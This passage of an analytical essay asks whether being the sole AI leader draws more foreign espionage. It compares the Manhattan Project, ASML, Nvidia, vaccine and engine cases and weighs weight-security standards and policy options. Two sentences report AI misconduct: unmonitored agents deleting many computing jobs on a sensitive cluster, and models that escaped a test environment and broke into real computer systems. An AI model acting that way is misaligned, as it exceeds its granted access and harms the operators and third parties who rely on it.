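Anthropic led alone with Mythos Preview for only a month, which was too short to show how foreign intelligence services treat a lasting leader, but other fields have longer records. If being the only holder of a technology attracts extra attacks, spies should have put more effort into the project that built the first atomic bomb than into any one of several competing vaccine developers. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows what they spent on either, so a comparison has to rely on rougher signs of effort, such as how many sources a service had, how long those sources stayed in place and how many other organisations the service attacked for the same purpose.

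### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. Its security officers kept the work secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, then an ally. According to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, Soviet spies penetrated the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, and several other sites.

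The Soviet Union had at least seven wartime sources at four atomic sites. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, list the four known sources at Los Alamos as Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Historians confirmed Seborer's spying only in 2019. George Koval, an agent of Soviet military intelligence, worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. The British physicist Alan Nunn May worked in Montreal, and the chemist Clarence Hiskey worked in Chicago. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* notes that prosecutors never indicted Hiskey.

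Fuchs, a senior physicist in the theoretical division, was probably the most valuable source. He supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and information on separating uranium. Hall independently described the same bomb, and Greenglass, an Army machinist, provided rough sketches of laboratory experiments. Because the accounts overlapped, Soviet scientists could check one against another before committing scarce materials to a design. A service that has already penetrated the only project in a field may therefore still have good reason to recruit more sources there.

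Soviet spying on Western atomic bomb research began before there was much to steal. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* recounts that when Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviet Union within days. The next year, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme. Western governments had revealed how much they valued the technology years before anyone had a working bomb, and Davidson and Hadshar expect a national AI project to signal a government's interest in much the same way.

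The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was similar to the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). The historian John Earl Haynes, quoted in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, says the Soviet Union would have built a bomb eventually, but that espionage made the work much faster and cheaper because its scientists could avoid approaches that had failed for the Americans. Another historian, David Holloway, judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so espionage saved it two or three years. Even with the stolen secrets, it still had to find uranium and build reactors.

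Soviet intelligence had to work less hard than the number of sources suggests. Fuchs and Hall both volunteered out of political conviction, so nobody had to find and persuade them. Haynes and his co-author Harvey Klehr identified 349 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, largely from intercepted cables, and only a few of them worked on the bomb. An intelligence service can make a target a top priority without devoting most of its agents to it, if the few it has there are well placed.

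The Soviet Union placed or accepted sources throughout the Manhattan Project and kept some of them for years. This fits the view that a sole leader attracts exceptional effort from foreign intelligence services. But the Manhattan Project was a government programme to build a weapon during a world war, and a private company's lead in AI may not alarm a rival state nearly as much.

### ASML's monopoly

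The Dutch company ASML is a closer parallel to a private AI leader. It is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. China can't buy them because the Dutch government has withheld export licences since 2019 and no other company sells a substitute.

The public record of espionage against ASML is modest. In 2015 the company disclosed that intruders had entered a limited part of its network. Dutch media blamed Chinese state hackers, though ASML did not confirm this. Employees of its American subsidiary took software code to XTAL, a start-up with Chinese backing, and a California court awarded ASML $845 million in 2019. In 2023 ASML said that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chip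 technology to a contact in Russia.

Only the 2015 intrusion looks like a state hacking operation, and insiders were responsible for the other three losses. The XTAL case was the most expensive, but the stolen software, which helps chipmakers correct the patterns they print, had competitors and wasn't part of the EUV monopoly. ASML rejected the suggestion that the Chinese state had organised that theft.

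The newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had been inside the network of the Dutch company NXP from late 2017 to early 2020. NXP makes chips for cars and payment cards, among other products, and has several strong competitors. If Chinese hackers had mainly attacked companies without substitutes, they would have had less reason to spend more than two years inside NXP.

The AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, has called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security. Its military counterpart, the MIVD, said in 2024 that Chinese spies had targeted the country's semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries. Because these assessments describe industries and don't rank companies, they don't show how much of the spying is directed at ASML.

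ASML's technology is also much harder to copy than an AI model. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers, and a thief with every drawing would still have to manufacture them. Hiring people who know how the machine works may be more useful than stealing drawings. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, though it had not yet produced working chips. Stolen model weights need only suitable computers to run, so an equally dominant AI developer may face more attacks than ASML's modest record suggests.

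### The allegations about Nvidia

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, though it has competitors. In autumn 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed China had recruited a business associate of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to spy on him. The associate was Alice Huang, who is not related to him and is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. The newspaper relied on unidentified sources, and NPR had not confirmed its report (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*, NPR, 2026).

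China's foreign ministry calls the allegations baseless and part of a smear campaign. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's claims, according to The Korea Times' *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang*. Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had affected national security or company secrets, and appointed independent directors to investigate. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later.

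Officials have since added details but have not settled whether there was an intelligence operation. Sharma (2026) reports in *Singapore says Alice Huang’s passport seized in 2025* that in November the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not concluded whether Huang was a spy. Mint reported that officials in Singapore suspected Chinese intelligence had recruited her. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that police there never investigated her for espionage. They investigated possible false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence against her, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning.

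Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to Congress in early December. Lawmakers said he had at times left his devices alone with Alice Huang, according to Eastland, Birnbaum and colleagues in *US lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO Huang of 'willful blindness' on China risks*. He said he had no reason to believe that anyone had tampered with the devices or taken anything, according to one lawmaker's account in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He told senators he had never given her sensitive information about Nvidia and did not believe she was a spy, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says Alice Huang sought job*.

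If the allegations are true, stealing chip designs may not have been the main purpose. Mathur, in *Why Nvidia's board is investigating CEO Jensen Huang*, cites the newspaper's account of a US government memo, according to which the operation also aimed to get Nvidia to support selling its most advanced chips to China. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at Britain's MI6, told Mint that nobody had offered solid evidence either way about Alice Huang, but he thought Jensen Huang would have been a Chinese target because he was close to President Trump and could influence American policy on chip exports.

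A dominant company can therefore attract spies who want to influence its country's government as well as steal its technology. If one AI company led alone, its head might have similar access to a president, and better protection for the model's weights would not stop spies from trying to influence that person.

China has other ways to get Nvidia's chips. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang acknowledged smugglers were taking computers containing them into China. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for possible smuggling. The company, which reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, denies wrongdoing. Finished chips can be used immediately, whereas making chips from a stolen design would require a sufficiently advanced factory, and China's lack of EUV machines limits the factories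 it can build.

KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told senators he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He also said that every global power wants the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia's market value grew from $420 billion in late 2022 to $4.5 trillion in November 2026. A company that becomes important so quickly may attract foreign intelligence services before its managers understand why.

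### Vaccine developers in 2020

Many organisations raced to develop COVID-19 vaccines. By mid-2020, the World Health Organization was tracking more than 150 candidates, and nobody knew which would work.

On 16 July 2020, British, American and Canadian security agencies warned that APT29, a hacking group they linked to Russian intelligence, had targeted organisations developing vaccines in all three countries. The agencies said the hackers were very likely trying to steal research, but their advisory did not name the targets or give their number.

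Five days later, US prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese hackers who had allegedly worked both for themselves and with the Ministry of State Security. The indictment described attacks on hundreds of organisations over about ten years. In 2020, the hackers allegedly searched for weaknesses in the networks of four American companies working on COVID-19 vaccines, antiviral drugs or test kits. They allegedly searched the networks of the two vaccine developers, in Maryland and Massachusetts, in January, soon after the companies' work became public. Prosecutors did not allege that the hackers had stolen vaccine research from either company.

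In November, Microsoft reported that Russian and North Korean groups had targeted seven companies working on vaccines or treatments in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. These counts can't be added together, because some companies may appear in more than one and the July advisory gives no number. But the reports show that hackers working for at least three states targeted several developers instead of waiting for a winner.

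As with near-peer AI labs, the developers used different methods and nobody could be sure which developer would lead, so a state had good reason to attack several.

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech pulled ahead in November, when they announced the first successful results from a large trial. In December, the European Medicines Agency, which had to approve their vaccine for the European Union, disclosed that hackers had accessed its documents about the vaccine. Moderna, which was close behind, said the hackers had seen some of its documents too. Attackers may have moved on to the front-runners, but a regulator holds the most information about companies whose products are nearly ready to sell, so hackers with no preference would probably have found the same files.

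The attacks were therefore widely spread, at least until a leader emerged. The known probes of individual companies in January look much less demanding than keeping a source inside Los Alamos for years. However, vaccine research would also lose its value sooner, since a state could expect to buy or develop its own vaccine soon.

### Aircraft engines and their parts

Only a few companies can build large engines for airliners, including General Electric (GE) and Safran, which work together, and their competitors Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce. In October 2018, US prosecutors charged ten people over a campaign to steal aircraft-engine technology between 2010 and 2015. Two were officers in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, and the others were hackers and company insiders.

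According to the indictment, the group broke into a French engine maker with help from two employees at its office in China. It also attacked companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the same kind of engine, and a gas-turbine maker in Los Angeles. The indictment covered about a dozen companies in all, some of them outside aerospace. Prosecutors charged far fewer people than the 1,000 in an OC5 operation, though they may have identified only some of those involved.

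The attacks hit many companies but had a narrow purpose. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop a comparable engine at the time, and each parts maker knew how to make a different piece of it, so stealing from one did not remove the need to steal from the others. Each near-peer AI lab, however, has a complete model, so the number of engine companies attacked is weak evidence of how many AI labs a thief would need to steal from.

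Xu Yanjun, another officer from the Jiangsu branch, recruited people instead of hacking into networks. From 2013, he approached employees of several leading aviation companies. Police in Belgium arrested him in 2018 after he travelled there to meet a GE engineer who was cooperating with the FBI. A US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Xu wanted information about GE's fan made from composite materials, which the Justice Department said no other company had been able to duplicate. Because the field had several leading companies, this is some of the better evidence that having an exclusive technology attracts espionage within an industry. But it is a single case, and Xu had also approached employees of other companies.

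### One holder and several holders compared

| Case | Holders | Known targets | Where the effort fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | one Allied project | one project, with at least seven sources at four sites | on the project from its earliest stages |
| ASML | one maker of EUV machines | one company, in four known cases | mostly insiders, while hackers also attacked NXP |
| Nvidia | one dominant company, with competitors | its chief executive, allegedly | possibly on influence as well as secrets |
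| COVID-19 vaccines | many developers | two vaccine companies in the US indictment, seven vaccine or treatment companies in Microsoft's count, others unnamed | spread before a front-runner emerged |
| Aircraft engines | a few engine makers and many suppliers | about a dozen companies in the 2018 indictment, and GE among others in Xu's case | spread across suppliers, with one officer seeking GE's unique fan |

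The Manhattan Project probably attracted more espionage than any single company in the other cases. But it was also by far the most valuable target, and its rivals' fear of the weapon could explain their effort even if three Allied projects had been building one. ASML is a better test of dominance among private companies, and its record doesn't show unusually heavy attacks. The case of GE's fan suggests that dominance does draw more attacks. Together, these cases make it plausible that being the only holder of a technology draws more espionage, but they don't show how much more.

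The vaccine and engine cases show more clearly that when several companies hold useful knowledge, foreign services attack several of them to steal it. Having more holders may reduce the effort against each one, but there is little sign that it reduces the total. Chinese services also collect widely dispersed knowledge. According to Mint, the British security service MI5 warned in September 2026 that a Chinese research institute was funding British academic work on AI and passing the results to China's main spy agency. More than 100 academics may have contributed without knowing it.

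A count of targets doesn't measure how much a service spent on each one. Public estimates of Chinese intelligence staffing don't include the number of people who worked on vaccines or engines, and a single well-placed agent may cost more than scanning a hundred networks. Indictments also describe only the operations that prosecutors could prove and chose to make public, which may not be typical.

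The record of espionage against the Manhattan Project is much more complete than the others because historians have had decades to study it, with access to decrypted cables and some Soviet records. The public knew of no Soviet spies in the project until Nunn May's arrest in 1946, and Seborer's role became public more than 70 years later. Comparing that record with ASML's known losses makes the recent attacks look smaller than they may have been.

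Large companies also attract spies for reasons unrelated to being the sole leader in their field. They have more employees to recruit, more suppliers to break into and more customers whose information is worth stealing. Nvidia became richer, more politically influential and more important to AI at the same time, so even a proven operation against its chief executive would not show which of these changes made him a target.

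## Whether a leader's security can stay ahead

The historical cases don't establish how much extra espionage a sole leader would attract, but a developer still has to decide early how much security to build. A new model can put a company ahead of its rivals within months, while the measures meant to stop the most capable states take years to put in place.

### Why the strongest defences are slow

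The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, lists the parts of SL5 that a developer would have to start years in advance. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company that had done the slow work beforehand could activate full protection within six months of deciding it was needed.

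Of the ten groups of requirements, those for buildings show the problem most clearly. Any computer with a network path to the protected weights would have to be in a "Red Zone", a space that meets American rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows, and shielding must stop radio signals from escaping. As much of this as possible has to be part of the original construction, so a company can't quickly convert an ordinary office or data centre.

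AI chips would need built-in security features to keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip and run only approved code. Chipmakers have to design these features before a chip goes into production, so a developer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later chip. According to the task force, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and commercial chip security doesn't try to stop physical attacks.

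Staff vetting takes time because the company has to build a system for it. Every employee would complete a form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company would also interview those in the most sensitive jobs and their references. It would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. But a private employer can use only the sources legally open to it, and the task force doubts that this is enough against a top-priority state operation. Government help might require new legislation.

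Some of the work also depends on research that may not succeed. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with, and the task force doesn't know whether long-distance links between sites can be secured against a leading state. A company could therefore finish its buildings on schedule and still fall short of SL5.

### Preparing before anyone leads

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the American government pay for much of this preparation. He judged that the country would be "years away" from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if its security depended on it.

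His plan for secure data centres shows why. The government would first study what such a site needs, then build small pilots that could run models but not train them. Full-scale sites would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help operate them. Building the pilots first would reveal design mistakes while they were still cheap to fix, but it would delay the large sites.

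Securing software is also slow, because the largest AI companies' code can run to billions of lines, and somebody has to audit it and rewrite the weak parts. Nevo wants the government to develop automated tools for this, share some of the anti-tampering technology it has kept to itself, and have its hackers attack the companies' defences every quarter.

Recent leads have been much shorter than any of these projects. They have typically lasted about seven weeks on Epoch's index, and Anthropic's lead in cyber ability apparently lasted about a month. Even a company that had done all the slow work and needed only six months to activate SL5 would have finished after leads of this length had ended, and about halfway through GPT-4's lead of roughly a year.

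A lead that short may also end before a foreign service has made much progress. If a lead lasts longer, the service could add an operation within months, while a company that had not prepared would still be waiting for buildings and chips.

To avoid this, a company has to prepare while it still has close competitors and doesn't know whether it will ever lead alone. If three labs are equally likely to pull ahead, each must pay the full cost of protection that it has a one-in-three chance of needing.

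A shared site would reduce this waste. Nevo suggests using the pilot facilities in an emergency to protect models whose importance becomes clear only after training. One site could then house the model of whichever company pulled ahead. But the company would still have to train its next model somewhere else, and its researchers and their methods would remain exposed.

### What developers say they can withstand

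In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it aims to protect its most capable models against most attackers, including cybercriminals, political hackers and corporate spies, a standard it calls ASL-3. Anthropic does not claim that it can keep out a state that specifically targets it.

Anthropic's security standard does not claim to protect against state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, or against about ten other groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack. It also excludes sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the model weights or can request temporary access. If Anthropic became the sole leader, it should expect a state-sponsored programme aimed specifically at it, which the standard does not cover.

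Until May 2025, ASL-3 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Foreign services recruit employees, so the wider exclusion leaves out one of the most likely ways of stealing a model. It also means that a developer can meet ASL-3 without reaching RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates.

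Anthropic has defences that would hinder a state attacker. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and makes privileged users log in again every hour. But its monitoring has gaps. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, describes AI agents that an employee had set to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring them, and the company noticed only after one had deleted a large number of computing jobs.

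The August report kept the exclusion for states and said that no frontier developer currently met that bar. Anthropic also expected the problem to get harder. Developers keep adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as developers block distillation and check their customers more carefully. These pressures would affect near-peers as well as a sole leader.

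Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the safeguards it had planned for more powerful models might be impossible without collective action. It replaced some firm commitments with public but non-binding goals, including "moonshot" research into unconventional security. Anthropic had launched those projects by April 2026, but starting the research doesn't yet protect model weights.

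OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The concern was misuse rather than theft. Nevo had earlier criticised OpenAI's general safety framework for promising no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He also noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Both criticisms predate the 2026 models, and either company may have put stronger security in place than it promised.

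Outsiders can only estimate how secure the labs are. Ladish's guess that most labs were at SL2 to SL3 dates from 2024, before Anthropic activated ASL-3. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field most needed, and procedures for auditing AI companies' security came seventh in importance. The security company Irregular, which employs several of the researchers, sells such audits and could profit from the recommendation. Still, a developer's claims about its own security will be hard to check until outsiders have a trusted way to inspect the labs.

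### More money, but more to guard

A sole leader should have more money for security than its rivals. Even near-peers can raise large sums. Anthropic, for example, has announced a single funding round of $65 billion. That round could pay for a secure data centre costing tens of billions, but doing so would use up much of the money the company had raised for computers and research.

The leader might also get more help from the government. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single lab can handle the threat from hostile states alone, and recommend that officials share classified intelligence with the labs and pay for protection that makes no commercial sense for the labs to buy. Officials could do this more thoroughly for one company than for five. Relying on the government for security would make the company less independent of it, which is part of the concentration of power that worries Davidson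 and Hadshar.

A sole leader still has more than one system to guard. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and directly from the company. A successful company needs more computers to serve its customers, and often more suppliers. One of the April breaches of Mythos Preview came through a supplier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed an error in an outside firm's test environment for letting its models reach the internet and break into real computer systems. No intruder got in that time, but the error was in a system that Anthropic did not run.

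A larger staff also gives a foreign service more people to recruit. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, one project with 1,000 employees replaces three labs with 100 each. Suppose the service has a one-in-1,000 chance of recruiting any given employee, and every employee has access to the weights.

| Arrangement | Chance of recruiting at least one person with access | Chance of recruiting two in the same organisation |
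|---|---|---|
| Three labs of 100 people | 26% | 1.4% |
| One project of 1,000 people | 63% | 26% |
| One project of 1,000 people, 100 with access | 10% | 0.5% |

The large project is much easier to infiltrate than the three labs together. If two people had to approve every use of the weights, a thief would have to recruit both, and the project's risk would fall to about what the three labs face without such a rule. Limiting access to 100 people would help even more. A growing leader can therefore offset much of the danger by limiting how many people have access.

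This works less well for algorithmic insights, because researchers need to know the methods they are improving. A real service would also choose whom to approach instead of trying employees at random, and would try harder against a more valuable project. If the chance of recruiting each person doubled, the risk when 100 people have access would rise from 10% to 18%.

### Paying for security with research speed

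SL5 would slow research. Under the task force's draft, the weights would sit in isolated enclaves that run only tested and digitally signed code. Researchers could not write and run programs interactively inside an enclave, though they would have more freedom elsewhere on the isolated network. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility. Staff would carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

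The standard is meant mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research. At that point, a model may be worth more inside the company than as a product, so the company would lose less by isolating it. A leader that still earned its money from customers would have to keep its best models accessible to them or give up some of the revenue that pays for security.

Better security could slow research enough to cancel most of its benefit. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and has a 50% chance of having its weights stolen in the next year, which would wipe out its lead. On average, it would keep three months of that lead. If better security cut the risk of theft to 10% but slowed research by a fifth, the leader would make 9.6 months of progress at its old pace while its rivals made 12, and its lead would shrink to 3.6 months. With the remaining risk of theft, it would keep about 3.2 months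 on average, only slightly more than before.

If security slowed research by a quarter, the average lead would fall to 2.7 months, and the leader would have been better off keeping its existing security. This comparison counts only the lead, and a government might accept a smaller one to keep a dangerous model out of other hands, even if the company would not. A longer lead also makes the security easier to justify, because a theft would erase more months of it while the slowdown would take away the same number.

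### Hiding the lead

To keep the odds of theft steady, a developer has to strengthen its defences in proportion to the value of what could be stolen, so it could also try to reduce that value, or foreign governments' estimate of it.

The simplest way for a leader to stay ahead of attackers is to keep quiet about its best model. In August, Anthropic instead revealed in its risk report that it had a stronger model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic kept developing its models while its rivals slowed down, it would most likely reach AGI first. A foreign intelligence service could read the same report and draw the same conclusion.

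A company that kept such a model secret would earn no customer revenue from it, and outside experts could not check whether it was dangerous. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and governments including California's have begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

A company also can't use secrecy to fool an intelligence service that already has a source inside it. The source might even report that the company is hiding something, which would make the model seem more important. Soviet interest in the atomic bomb grew partly because Western physicists had stopped publishing.

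### Sharing older models

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, suggest requiring the leading project to sell the weights of older models to other AGI projects. The rule would cover models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of the leader's best one. They proposed this to stop the leader from gaining overwhelming power, but it could also reduce what a thief would gain by stealing from it.

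At the recent growth rate of about fifteenfold a year, a tenfold difference in effective computing power takes about ten months to build up. If the leader shares a model that far behind its best, a state 18 months behind could gain eight months by stealing the shared model from a buyer. The state would then gain only ten more months by robbing the leader, instead of 18. A state six months behind would gain nothing from the shared model, because its own would already be better.

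China is much closer to the second position, and anyone can already download models that trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. So the tenfold rule would barely reduce theft today. Sharing models trained with a third of the leader's effective computing power would cut the gap to about five months, but it would help the leader's competitors far more.

Every buyer would also have a copy to protect. If each of three buyers had an independent 20% chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. The stolen model would be older than the leader's best, but the thief could run it without restrictions and study it for clues to the leader's methods. A state far behind might therefore get most of what it wanted by stealing from the buyer with the weakest security.

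### Selling wider access

The leader could instead let more people use its models without giving them the weights. Forethought proposes requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. Friendly governments and companies would then have less reason to steal a model, and the leader could still monitor customers and cut them off.

Wider access gives rivals more answers to use for distillation. Anthropic shortens or paraphrases parts of its models' reasoning to make the answers less useful for training, and tests showed that this helped in coding and cyber tasks. But as of August it had applied these defences only to Fable 5 and called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them, according to rud.is.

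A state that wants a model for attacks or secret work will not be satisfied with access the developer can monitor. To satisfy it, the developer would have to remove its safeguards and monitoring, which would give the state much of what it would otherwise have stolen. Wider access is therefore more likely to reduce theft for commercial purposes than for military ones.

### Threatening to retaliate

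The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the top priority. If it worked, a state considering an attack would weigh the punishment against the value of the model.

In the Tullock model, a sole leader with a defence of 25 and a prize of 100 loses its weights half the time. Suppose the thief expects a successful theft to bring punishment worth 50, after allowing for the chance of not being caught. The theft is then worth only 50 to the thief, which cuts its effort from 25 to about 10 and succeeds 29% of the time. Without the threat of punishment, the leader would have to double its defence to achieve the same result.

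A threat to punish theft works only if the victim can discover the theft and identify the thief, and if the government is willing to carry out a punishment the thief fears. The United States could threaten to cut off more of China's chip supply, but each restriction it imposes for other reasons leaves it with less to threaten. Punishment could also provoke retaliation against American companies or, in a crisis, make a wider conflict more likely.

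A developer can't make these threats itself, so it would depend on the government to decide when a theft was worth a confrontation. A public promise to defend one company's weights would also send a signal similar to that of a national project. It might deter a cautious state but convince a more determined one that the model was worth the risk.
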